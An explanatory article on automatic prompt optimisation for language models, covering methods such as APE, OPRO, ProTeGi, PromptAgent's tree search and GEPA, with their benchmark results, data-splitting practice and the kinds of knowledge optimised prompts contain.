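# Language models that optimise their own prompts, and what those prompts leave out

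## How a language model can optimise a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and writes text to follow it. The text a person gives it with a task is the prompt, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested several openings on PaLM 2-L, a Google model, with a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. The model answered 71.8% of the problems correctly with "Let's think step by step.", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." and 49.4% with a sentence that merges the two.

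Many prompts consist of standing instructions, a block of text that a company writes once and places before every task. Writing good instructions takes a lot of trial and error, which prompt optimisation automates. A program searches for the prompt that scores best on a set of sample tasks, without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. *p1* (2026), a study of when such searches succeed, lists the advantages over fine-tuning (further training of the weights): the base model stays intact, deployment is easy, and the method often works without access to the model's internals. A firm that only rents a model can therefore use it.

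In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that books meetings in a company calendar at the automation company UiPath. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, which here are functions that list free slots or create an event. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5, it scored 44.0% on requests it had not seen before with the starting prompt, and 85.9% with an optimised one.

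### The loop

Nearly all the methods share one skeleton. For the calendar assistant it goes like this:

1. An engineer writes a seed prompt, perhaps no more than "You book meetings for staff. Use the calendar tools to carry out each request."
2. The target model, which is the model that does the work, handles a batch of sample requests under that prompt. One run on one request, with its score, is a rollout. The full record of the run, with reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and error messages, is a trace.
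3. A scoring rule marks each rollout. Dumitrescu and colleagues combined a check that the booked slot meets the request's constraints (or that the assistant booked nothing when no slot fits), a language model's judgement of the assistant's report, and a count of scheduling calls.
4. An optimiser model receives the current prompt, some evidence of how it fared, and a meta-prompt, the instructions for writing a better one. It writes one or more new versions.
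5. The program scores the new versions in the same way and keeps the best.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The winner then faces requests that played no part in the search, and its score on those is the one to report.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, put the goal in symbols. With slightly different letters, it is to find

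$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[f(p,x,y)\right]$$

where $x$ is a task, $y$ the desired output, and $f$ the score the target model earns on $x$ under the prompt $p$. Nobody can compute that expectation, because it ranges over every task that might come up, so an average over samples stands in for it. And since $p$ is a piece of ordinary text, a program that can reach the model only from outside has no slope to follow towards a better one. It has to propose, measure and propose again.

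The methods differ mostly in steps 4 and 5: how much evidence the optimiser receives, from a single number to many complete traces, and how many candidates are kept after each round. Rollouts are the usual measure of how much compute a method uses. Dumitrescu and colleagues score the whole training set once for the seed prompt and once per round of revision, so five rounds on 150 questions take 900 rollouts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, as both optimiser and target, a run of that size cost them about $2.30.

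### Tasks for studying, for choosing and for reporting

Careful experimenters split the sample tasks into three sets that do not overlap. They use the training set to find errors for the optimiser to analyse, the validation set to choose which candidate prompt to keep, and the test set only after the search is over. *BT-APE* (2026), a method for classifying software requirements, splits its data 30/30/40 and uses the test set only once.

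If the optimiser sees the tasks its prompt will be tested on, it can write their answers into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much this raises the score on a legal benchmark where the task is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The optimised prompt scored 73.4% when the 64 test items were hidden from the optimiser, and 95.3% when the optimiser received them as feedback.

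Choosing among candidate prompts inflates scores even when nothing is copied. A measured score depends partly on the prompt's quality and partly on luck, so a program that keeps the top-scoring prompt tends to pick one that was lucky. Luck has a considerable effect on small sets. In Mitra and Mahmud's records, GPT-4o-mini solved 4 of 30 competition maths problems under one prompt, then 3 of 30 under the identical prompt. In one of their hearsay runs, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 items, while the test score rose only from 35 to 36 correct out of 49. Across 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test.

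The gain from optimising a prompt sometimes disappears on new examples. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automatic checks on AI-written clinical notes, found gains of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to choose a prompt, but no gain on 47 others. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the prompt that the search chose on 24 validation tasks still raised the average reward on 500 unseen tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on validation.

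Some researchers choose prompts by training accuracy instead of using a separate validation set. Yang and colleagues did so after checking that validation accuracy tracked training accuracy, though their training accuracy is often 5 to 20% higher than their test accuracy. Dumitrescu and colleagues also choose on the training set. They argue that if a company has few labelled examples, splitting them would leave too few for either training or reliable validation. That seems reasonable for a firm with forty logged booking requests, but it makes the locked test set more important.

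A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it can miss failures on other kinds of input. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that accumulate narrow, sample-specific instructions. These prompts keep performing on unseen tasks of the familiar kind but degrade on harder or slightly shifted ones. A booking prompt tuned on a year of requests from a London office could pass every test drawn from that year, then make mistakes on requests from a new Singapore office.

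### Three early methods

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues, gives a language model a few input-output pairs, five in the main experiments, and asks it for an instruction that could have produced them. The program samples many such instructions, scores them all on a small random subset of the training data, drops the weak ones and evaluates the rest further. A model can also paraphrase the remaining instructions for another round, but this added little. APE gives the model no information about why an instruction failed. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks tested.

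In OPRO (Yang et al., 2023), the optimiser reads a meta-prompt that lists the best 20 instructions so far, from worst to best, with their scores and three sample problems. At each step it writes eight new instructions, aiming for higher scores, and these join the pool. On the maths problems, the search started from "Let's solve the problem.", which scored 60.8%, and reached "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which scored 80.2%. In a control run, the optimiser wrote 50 instructions at once without seeing earlier scores, and none beat the starting phrase, which shows that the improvement depended on the history.

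In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), Pryzant, Iter and colleagues introduce ProTeGi, a program that collects examples the current prompt gets wrong and asks a model what is wrong with the prompt. The model then writes an edited prompt for each criticism, and the program carries the four best prompts into the next round. The criticisms are the "gradients" of the title, a comparison that *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes. On four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and an APE-style search by 3.9%. Test scores peaked after about three steps, possibly because of overfitting.

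Later methods have overtaken all three. Dumitrescu and colleagues class them as a first line of work that optimises only a single prompt. They compare their own optimiser with newer ones that can revise several prompts in a pipeline at once. PromptAgent, which runs a tree search over edits written by a language model, also belongs to the single-prompt line.

### The same model, or a stronger one

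The optimiser and the target can be the same model, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2-L wrote "Break this down." for itself and reached 79.9% on the maths problems. This is what people usually mean by a model improving its own prompt, though it involves less introspection than the phrase suggests. The model has the same weights in both roles but works in separate calls, so the optimiser's only information about the target's mistakes is what the program gives it.

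In much of the literature, a stronger model instead writes the prompt for a weaker, cheaper one. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 write for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested both arrangements and found that a stronger writer helped only in some cases. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, switching to GPT-5 as the optimiser raised the test score on a fact-checking benchmark from 54.3% to 59.1%, but made almost no difference on a question-answering benchmark (68.5% against 68.2%). Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, improved from 46.0% to 93.7% at looking up insurance claims with a prompt it wrote itself, but only to 87.4% with GPT-5's prompt. Similarly, in 2023, PaLM 2-L scored lower on maths with a prompt written by GPT-4 (74.5%) than with one it wrote itself. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that small models had trouble optimising prompts, so the Qwen result is probably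 due in part to two years of improvement in small models.

A prompt tuned for one model can also help or harm another. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, a prompt tuned for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.74 to 52.28, while a prompt tuned for Google's Gemini lowered it to 23.64. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%.

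A stronger optimiser can write facts into the prompt that the target model does not know, whereas a model optimising its own prompt can include only what it already knows and what the rollouts reveal. Large gains under a stronger optimiser may therefore come partly from a transfer of knowledge between models, as Dumitrescu and colleagues suspect is the case on public benchmarks.

### What a sentence in a prompt can carry

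Suppose the search for a better booking prompt ends with these four sentences (an invented example):

> Before you book, check the chosen time against every condition in the request.
>
> For two or three weeks each March, London is four hours ahead of New York instead of five.
>
> The find_slots tool returns times in UTC, whatever the user's time zone.
>
> The book_room tool returns "ok" even when the booking fails, so look up the booking afterwards.

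The sentence about reading the whole request is a general instruction. It tells the model how to go about the work, and could also be used in a prompt for an unrelated task, such as filing tax returns. The sentence about London is domain knowledge, a fact about the subject that holds wherever anyone schedules meetings. The sentences about find_slots and book_room are environment knowledge, which consists of facts about the particular setting the agent acts in, such as its tools, layout, rules, quirks and past failures.

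The test for telling domain knowledge from environment knowledge is whether a sentence would still be true if the assistant moved to another company with different calendar software. The London sentence would stay true, but the find_slots sentence would become false or meaningless. "Do not book meetings on Friday afternoons" may look like ordinary good manners, but it is environment knowledge if it is in the prompt because this company has such a rule.

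An optimiser that had never encountered the calendar system could write the first two sentences. Any competent model can produce the advice about reading carefully, and one with enough general knowledge can produce the fact about the clocks. The sentences about the tools have to come from a person who has used the system, from its documentation, or from traces in which the assistant ran into the problem. An optimiser might still guess that the times are in UTC, as they are in a lot of software, and a rise in the score would then confirm the guess. It would be much harder to guess that the system reports "ok" even when a room is refused.

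Real prompts contain all three kinds. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." is only a general instruction. In the same experiments, GPT-4 wrote a prompt of about fifty words on picking out the important numbers, choosing the operations and rounding sensibly, which is also only general instruction, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily contain other kinds of content. The hearsay prompt that GPT-5 wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini in Mitra and Mahmud's study is full of domain knowledge. The seed prompt was only "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay." The optimised version has six steps, including the rule that questions, commands and offers do not count as statements, and a lawyer could have written it without seeing any test cases.

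An optimiser can write harmful instructions when it lacks knowledge of the environment. In the insurance-claims task of Dumitrescu and colleagues, the software requires an agent to finish by calling a particular tool. The optimiser, GPT-5, could see what fields the answer should contain but not this requirement. In several optimisation runs, its first revision told the agent to return the answer as JSON, a common text format for structured data. This is usually sensible advice, but here it meant that some of the agent's runs never ended and their answers were never scored. The instruction stayed because each later version of the prompt built on the one before. The optimised prompt scored 80.2%, and 94.4% after the researchers changed the software so that every run had to end in a scored answer.

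Knowledge of this kind also goes out of date. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that meets new products and revised company policies after deployment. When the firm in the example replaces its booking software, the two tool sentences become wrong, while the advice about reading carefully and the fact about London still hold.

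## Benchmark experiments: PromptAgent's tree search

In *PromptAgent*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the detailed prompts that experts usually write by hand for difficult tasks, with definitions, advice on tricky cases and a fixed output format. Their method is an early but limited counterexample to the frequent complaint that prompt optimisation ends in short, generic instructions. The early methods lend that complaint some support, since OPRO's best-known maths prompt is ten words long.

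### Prompts as positions in a tree

PromptAgent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning algorithm best known from programs that play Go, with prompts in place of board positions. A Go program cannot examine every line of play, so it follows a few promising ones in depth and uses the results to decide where to look next.

A *state* is one version of the prompt, and the seed prompt is the root of the tree. An *action* is a piece of written feedback on the target model's mistakes. Applying the feedback to a prompt gives a new prompt, which becomes a child of the old one. The *reward* is the new prompt's score on a held-out set, by default 150 examples taken from the training data.

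To produce an action, the program draws five training examples and runs the target model on them. If the model answers all five correctly, the program draws again until it finds an error. The optimiser then receives the current prompt and, for each error, the question, the model's full response, its prediction and the correct answer. In a first meta-prompt, the program tells the optimiser to explain why the current prompt led to each wrong answer and to list everything that could improve that prompt. In a second, it repeats the errors, adds this feedback and all the earlier prompts on the same path, and tells the optimiser to write a new prompt that fixes the problems. Neither meta-prompt limits the length of the new prompt.

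ProTeGi also turns criticisms into edits, so PromptAgent is new mostly in how it chooses which prompt to revise next. ProTeGi drops all but the best few prompts after each round, while PromptAgent keeps the whole tree and can return to a prompt it left several iterations ago. Wang and colleagues wanted this because some feedback adds details of a single example that don't help on the rest of the task, and the search needs to be able to abandon the resulting prompt.

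### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration adds a path to the tree or extends an old one, in four steps.

**Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves down, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a prompt that has no children. It chooses with a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left(Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s_a)}}\right)$$

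Here $s$ is the prompt the program has reached, $a$ is any piece of feedback it has already applied to $s$, and $s_a$ is the resulting child prompt. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the reward from following that branch. $N(s)$ and $N(s_a)$ count how often the search has visited the parent and the child, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches. Wang and colleagues used 2.5.

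Suppose the seed prompt for a disease-extraction task has three children (the numbers are invented). Prompt A warns against confusing diseases with genes, prompt B asks for abbreviations to be included, and prompt C asks the model to read the sentence twice. The search has passed through the seed six times, so $\ln N(s) = 1.79$.

| Child | $Q$ | Visits | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
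| A | 2.90 | 3 | 1.93 | 4.83 |
| B | 2.30 | 2 | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| C | 1.80 | 1 | 3.35 | **5.15** |

The program picks C, even though it has the worst record, because a single visit is weak evidence. If the new path through C also turns out badly and C's $Q$ falls to 1.70, its total drops to 4.17 on the next iteration, and the search returns to A, which has 4.91. With $c = 1$, the program would have chosen A straight away.

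In the expansion step, the program draws three batches of training examples for the prompt it has reached, gets feedback on the errors in each batch, and has the optimiser write one or two new prompts per batch. It then scores all the new prompts on the held-out set.

In the simulation step, PromptAgent expands the best-scoring new prompt in the same way, then the best of that prompt's children, and so on. The path ends at a depth limit of four, six or eight, depending on the setting. Beyond depth two, it can also end early if a prompt scores below the average of its parent's and the seed prompt's scores, or above every prompt found so far.

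During **back-propagation**, the program goes back up the path and updates $Q$ for each prompt on it. It adds up the rewards from that prompt to the end of the path, then averages that sum with the sums from earlier paths through the same prompt. Because $Q$ averages sums, its values in the example are larger than 1, and a branch with long paths tends to get a higher $Q$ than an equally good branch with short ones.

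The search ends after 12 iterations. The program then finds the path with the highest average reward and returns the best prompt on that path, which isn't always the highest-scoring prompt in the tree. This rule may protect somewhat against lucky scores, since a mediocre prompt with one fluke result will often have mediocre neighbours.

The search uses many rollouts by current standards. In the runs at the usual value of $c$ for which Wang and colleagues give counts, the trees held between 36 and 55 prompts. Scoring 50 prompts on 150 examples each takes 7,500 rollouts, more than eight times as many as a five-round run by Dumitrescu and colleagues.

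### Results on twelve tasks

Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the target and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the optimiser. Six of their tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems on which language models of the time did poorly, such as naming a shape from its drawing commands or working out when a person was free to visit a museum. Three were biomedical: extracting disease names, rating the similarity of two sentences, and answering medical exam questions. The other three were general language tasks, such as distinguishing subjective from objective text.

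The experiments compared PromptAgent with the short human prompts that usually came with the datasets, with APE, and with chain-of-thought examples, which are sample questions with the reasoning written out. The scores are averages over each group of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Human prompt | Chain-of-thought examples | APE | PromptAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from BIG-Bench Hard | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.802 |
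| Three biomedical | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.582 | 0.655 |
| Three general language | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.778 | 0.868 |

PromptAgent had the best score on eleven of the twelve tasks. The exception was Object Counting, where the model adds up the items in a list. PromptAgent scored 0.860 on this task, while chain-of-thought examples scored 0.960. Wang and colleagues explain that many BIG-Bench Hard tasks need solutions in a strict format, which examples convey easily. Counting is an extreme case, because an example that keeps a running total down a list is more useful than several sentences of instructions.

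In another baseline, Wang and colleagues gave similar errors to a ChatGPT plugin running on GPT-4 and asked it to improve the prompts. On disease extraction, its prompt scored 0.125, against 0.521 for the human prompt it was meant to improve. On a task about whether one statement follows from another, it scored 0.339 against 0.714. PromptAgent used the same optimiser model, so a strong model that reads errors can still make a prompt much worse without a proper search.

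These scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 already reached 0.980 on one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks with the plain human prompt. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models were close to perfect on many of the benchmark's tasks, and it introduces a harder replacement. Newer optimisers include MIPROv2, GEPA and ACE. PromptAgent remains useful because Wang and colleagues published every final prompt and, for one task, the path that led to it.

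### How one prompt grew

The disease-extraction task uses sentences from biomedical abstracts, and the model has to list the diseases each one mentions. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed diseases that are right with the share of right answers that the model listed. The seed prompt was a single sentence:

> Extract the disease or condition from the sentence, if any is mentioned.

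It scored 0.521 on the test set. In one typical mistake, on a sentence about "the c2 deficiency gene", the model included the word "gene" when the correct answer is "c2 deficiency".

GPT-4's feedback in the first round was that the model should separate diseases from the genes and other factors associated with them, and should consider variant names and abbreviations. The revised prompt included both points, and the score rose to 0.609.

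In the next batch of errors, the model had confused diseases with proteins and pathways, and had read general biological terms as parts of disease names. GPT-4's feedback singled out the word "locus". The new prompt told the model to exclude genes, proteins and pathways, and explained that "locus" means a place in the genome and is not part of a disease name. The score went to 0.622.

In the third round, the model listed "PAH" as a disease, and GPT-4 pointed out that PAH is a gene. The revised prompt included a warning about genes "like PAH" and inheritance patterns such as "autosomal dominant", and it scored 0.645. The prompt had grown from 12 words to about 120.

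The first and most general revision accounts for 0.088 of the total gain of 0.124. The later rules are more specific, added less to the score, and are riskier to use on other datasets. Doctors use PAH as an abbreviation for pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease, so a model that followed the rule about PAH on heart-clinic notes might leave out correct answers.

The correct answers in the training examples showed that PAH was not on the list of diseases, but not why. The explanation in these rules that PAH is a gene must have come from the wording of the sentence or from what GPT-4 already knew. GPT-3.5, the target model, may have known it too. It had surely seen the word "locus" many times in training, and a reminder of its meaning might have helped just by prompting it to use that knowledge.

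### How much the tree adds

To measure the value of the tree, Wang and colleagues replaced only the search on five of the twelve tasks, keeping the feedback and rewriting steps. They tried three alternatives, each of which explored 72 prompts. The first generated all 72 directly from the seed and kept the best. The second, greedy search, revised the prompt eight times in a row, generating nine versions each time and continuing from the best one. The third, beam search, carried three prompts forward at each level, much as ProTeGi does.

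The single round of revision averaged 0.635, greedy search 0.698, beam search 0.697 and the full tree search 0.754. On the same five tasks, the human prompts averaged 0.472 and APE 0.651. One round of error feedback, with 72 attempts, did about as well as APE, which used no error feedback but tried 150 prompts. Revising repeatedly added about six points, and tree search added almost six more.

The last of these gains is the least certain, because several of the test sets are small and the tree search often beat the best alternative by only a few questions: one out of 100 on causal judgement, two out of 40 on sentence similarity, and four out of 79 on questions about a table of penguins. It led by more questions on naming shapes (12 out of 200) and on telling subjective text from objective (28 out of 1,000). It also beat or matched every alternative on all five tasks, which is some evidence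 that it works better. But PromptAgent chose among three settings on each task by held-out score, and each extra setting gave it another chance to find a good prompt.

The same caution applies to the tests of the search's own settings. Wang and colleagues found that scores fell slightly on all three tasks they tried when they used 16 iterations instead of 12, and they attribute this to overfitting. On two of the tasks, the drop was a single question. Their test of $c$ shows more about the shape of the tree than about the scores. At $c = 1$ the search followed a single path, and at $c = 4$ it began a new one almost every time. For the penguin task at $c = 2.5$, the paper lists 0.700 in this test but 0.873 in its main results, probably by mistake.

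Searching deeper in the tree improved accuracy quickly at first, then made little difference. Wang and colleagues plotted average accuracy at each level of the tree for an epistemic reasoning task, which requires the model to distinguish what a sentence establishes from what someone in it merely believes. Test accuracy was 0.452 for the human prompt, 0.613 after one revision, 0.776 after two and 0.790 after three. It then stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 through the sixth level.

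Srivastava and Yao (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models*, found an even earlier plateau with stronger models. They reran PromptAgent's search with DeepSeek-R1, o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o on event extraction, the task of finding the events in a text and who or what played each role. A tree one level deep, with only three new prompts, raised the score by roughly 14 to 23 points, depending on the model. Searching to depth five added 4.3 points for DeepSeek-R1, 2.8 for o1 and a little over one for each of the other two. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers scored these runs on the same development set they used to choose the prompts.

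If most of the gain comes in the first few revisions, an elaborate search may be unnecessary, as Dumitrescu and colleagues argue. Their optimiser follows one line of revisions, similar to the greedy search that PromptAgent's tree search outperformed in 2023, and returns to an earlier version when a change makes the prompt worse. On most of their public benchmarks it matched or beat more complicated methods while using two to seven times fewer rollouts. They did not test it against PromptAgent, but the optimiser models of 2026 make better revisions than GPT-4 did, which leaves less for a search to repair.

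### The same prompts on other models

Wang and colleagues also gave the prompts they had tuned on GPT-3.5, unchanged, to GPT-4 and the weaker PaLM 2. On GPT-4, PromptAgent's prompts averaged 0.839 over the twelve tasks, against 0.762 for APE's and 0.759 for the human ones, and they tied with or beat both on eleven tasks. PaLM 2 did badly with every kind of prompt. PromptAgent's still had the highest average, 0.441 against 0.392 for the human prompts, but they scored highest on only seven tasks. On one task, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, PaLM 2 scored 0.380 with the short human prompt and 0.230 with the long optimised one.

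The prompt for disease extraction transferred well. It improved GPT-4 from 0.588 to 0.697 and PaLM 2 from 0.016 to 0.177. Facts about what counts as a disease name seem to help whichever model is given them. The medical exam prompt transferred less well. It raised GPT-3.5 from 0.508 to 0.570, but GPT-4 only from 0.770 to 0.774, a difference of two questions out of 500.

The contents of the exam prompt suggest a reason. It has roughly 375 words, compared with 12 in the human prompt, but contains almost no medicine. The closest it comes to medical facts is saying that timing matters in diagnosis and that some symptoms point to a state such as menopause. Most of it is advice to treat each case as a puzzle, weigh every symptom, avoid hasty conclusions and check all the answer options, which GPT-4 presumably did without being asked.

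### Length, knowledge and where the knowledge stops

PromptAgent's prompts grew on all twelve tasks. In the first version of the paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) described them as "typically more elaborate" than human or APE prompts, and suggested that later work might compress them. The prompts grew partly because each revision addresses a new batch of errors, the optimiser sees the earlier prompts on the path, and nothing in its instructions encourages brevity. Length also depends on which model is the optimiser. In Srivastava and Yao's experiments with the same kind of search, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the shortest and most effective prompts of the four models.

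Wang and colleagues call their prompts rich in domain insight, but Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) disagree in *Beyond Elicitation*. They ran PromptAgent, OPRO and ProTeGi (under its other name, APO) on questions that need specialist knowledge, using two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then counted the domain-specific points in each optimised prompt. All three methods ended with fewer than 15. Xu and colleagues also measured how much each revision improved accuracy on the batch of examples it was supposed to fix, and the average gain was below 20% for every method. They were arguing for their own rival method, which asks the optimiser to identify missing knowledge and add it to the prompt.

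The two accounts can be reconciled. The disease-extraction prompt, Wang and colleagues' main example, contains perhaps seven facts: that genes, proteins, pathways and inheritance patterns are not diseases, that "locus" is a place in the genome, and that abbreviations and broad categories count. That is well under Xu and colleagues' limit of 15. Seven facts can be enough for a task with a few recurring confusions, but they would address few of the questions the model gets wrong on an exam covering all of medicine.

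Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that PromptAgent depends on what the optimiser already knows. They expect trouble in highly specialised fields, or where the relevant data are scarce or protected, as with patient records. They propose remedies such as looking up outside documents, combining GPT-4 with a specialist model and asking human experts, but did not test them. They did test a weaker optimiser, with GPT-3.5 writing prompts for itself. Disease extraction then scored 0.615 instead of 0.645, sentence similarity 0.675 instead of 0.750, and telling subjective text from objective 0.747 instead of 0.806. The three lower scores are still well above those of the human prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search finds useful insights beyond what the optimiser brings. That seems right for these tasks, where a model can learn a lot from seeing its wrong answers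 beside the correct ones.

The correct answers can even reveal facts that general knowledge would not supply. In the question-sorting task, the dataset's labels also put questions about groups and organisations in the "human being" category, and PromptAgent's prompt includes this rule. APE, working from batches of five examples, wrote a prompt that told the model to ignore the "abbreviation" category on the grounds that none of the questions were about it. Both instructions are about one dataset and would be useless or wrong on another, so they closely resemble environment knowledge. Similarly, annotators in event extraction follow rules that the official guidelines do not fully record, and Srivastava and Yao found that the optimised prompts contained extraction rules and exceptions resembling those guidelines.

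PromptAgent could pick up such conventions because every task consisted of separate questions with known answers, so each mistake came with its correction. Many real jobs have no answer key, and *UPA* (2026), a later tree search, does not require one. It compares each new prompt's outputs with those of its parent prompt on a batch of queries and uses the result as the reward.

An answer key would also not be enough for an agent. In all twelve tasks, the model read a question and wrote a reply. It called no tools and its replies changed nothing, so there was no environment to learn about. PromptAgent's error record accordingly holds the question, the reply and the correct answer, with no place for tool calls and their outputs. If the method were tuning the calendar assistant, the optimiser would learn that a meeting was missing from the calendar, but not that the booking tool had returned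 "ok".

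## Benchmark experiments: optimisers that read whole traces

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave their optimiser the whole trace, which PromptAgent's optimiser did not have, and whatever the scoring program prints before it reduces the result to a number. Researchers now test many new optimisers against GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto).

GEPA can also tune a system that calls a model several times per task. One system tested answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches with the question, and the first call summarises the results. A second call writes a new search query for the missing facts, a third summarises the new results, and a fourth answers the question. Each call, or module, has its own prompt. The seed prompt for the query writer was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce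 the fields query." This gives the model little indication that the query should look for facts missing from the first summary.

### What the optimiser reads

A scoring program often has more information than it reports. A compiler lists the errors in code that then scores zero, and a program that checks search results can identify the missing articles. GEPA uses a feedback function that returns this kind of information as text along with the score. For HotpotQA, the text lists the relevant articles that the system had still not found at each stage. The text is less detailed for other tasks, and someone has to write the function for each task.

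The trace shows what each module did and the feedback shows what went wrong, so the optimiser can work out which module was responsible. An optimiser with both could infer that an "ok" from the calendar assistant's booking tool doesn't mean the booking succeeded.

### One round of the search

The program first scores the seed prompts on every task in a validation set. In each round it takes one version of the system from its pool, picks the next module in turn and runs the system on three training tasks. The optimiser reads the module's prompt, the three traces and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. The meta-prompt contains instructions to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and to include it in the new prompt, along with any strategy that would work in general.

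The program then reruns the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the average score improves, it scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, it drops the edit. At the end, it returns the version with the best validation average.

On HotpotQA, which has 300 validation tasks, an edit that fails the small test uses six rollouts, and one that passes uses 306. Even so, validation uses most of the budget. The HotpotQA run with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, had 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 22 full validations. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) postpone validation. They build a pool of 100 prompts using only the small tests, then validate 20 of them, whereas GEPA used 30 validations. They tried two ways of choosing the 20, and one or the other gave the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

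### Why the pool keeps prompts with low averages

An obvious way to choose the next prompt to revise is to take the one with the best average. GEPA instead keeps every version that has the best score on at least one validation task. Suppose three prompts for the calendar assistant have these scores on five requests (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Two time zones | Room taken | No free slot | Recurring meeting | Simple booking | Average |
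|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Prompt A does at least as well as B on every request and better on one, so the program stops using B as a starting point. C has the worst average, but it stays because it is the only prompt that handles recurring meetings. The program then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of requests on which that prompt has the best score, ties included. A has four and C has two, so the next revision has a two-in-three chance of starting from A and otherwise starts from C.

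A search that always revised A would have to rediscover how to handle recurring meetings. It can also get stuck after one big improvement and use the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine the same prompt. Agrawal and colleagues show a run in which this happened.

The GEPA paper also compared rules for choosing which prompt to revise, using Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks and changing nothing else. The seed prompts averaged 48.8. Always revising the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, keeping the best four raised it to 54.0, and GEPA's pool raised it to 61.3. The other two rules each ended below the seed prompt on one of the four benchmarks. GEPA's lead of more than six points is close to that of PromptAgent's tree over greedy search.

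GEPA can also merge two versions that share an ancestor and have improved different modules, by taking the better prompt for each module. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks slightly, from 65.2 to 66.4, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4.

### Six benchmarks, and a comparison with training the weights

Of the other five benchmarks, HoVer requires the system to find every Wikipedia article needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, such as using a certain word three times. Its test instructions differ from those in training. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from a stronger outside model without passing on the user's private details. AIME-2025 consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and LiveBench-Math is a regularly updated set of maths questions.

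Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two established methods. MIPROv2 writes a set of candidate instructions and worked examples, then uses a statistical model of the scores to look for a good combination. It had about the same number of rollouts as GEPA. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. It generates a group of answers to each task and makes the better ones in the group more likely. It had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. The results for Qwen3 8B, in per cent, were:

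| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

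GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average, and Agrawal and colleagues report that it used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts it took to find the winning prompt. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts because nobody could know at that point whether a better prompt would turn up. Counting all rollouts, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO.

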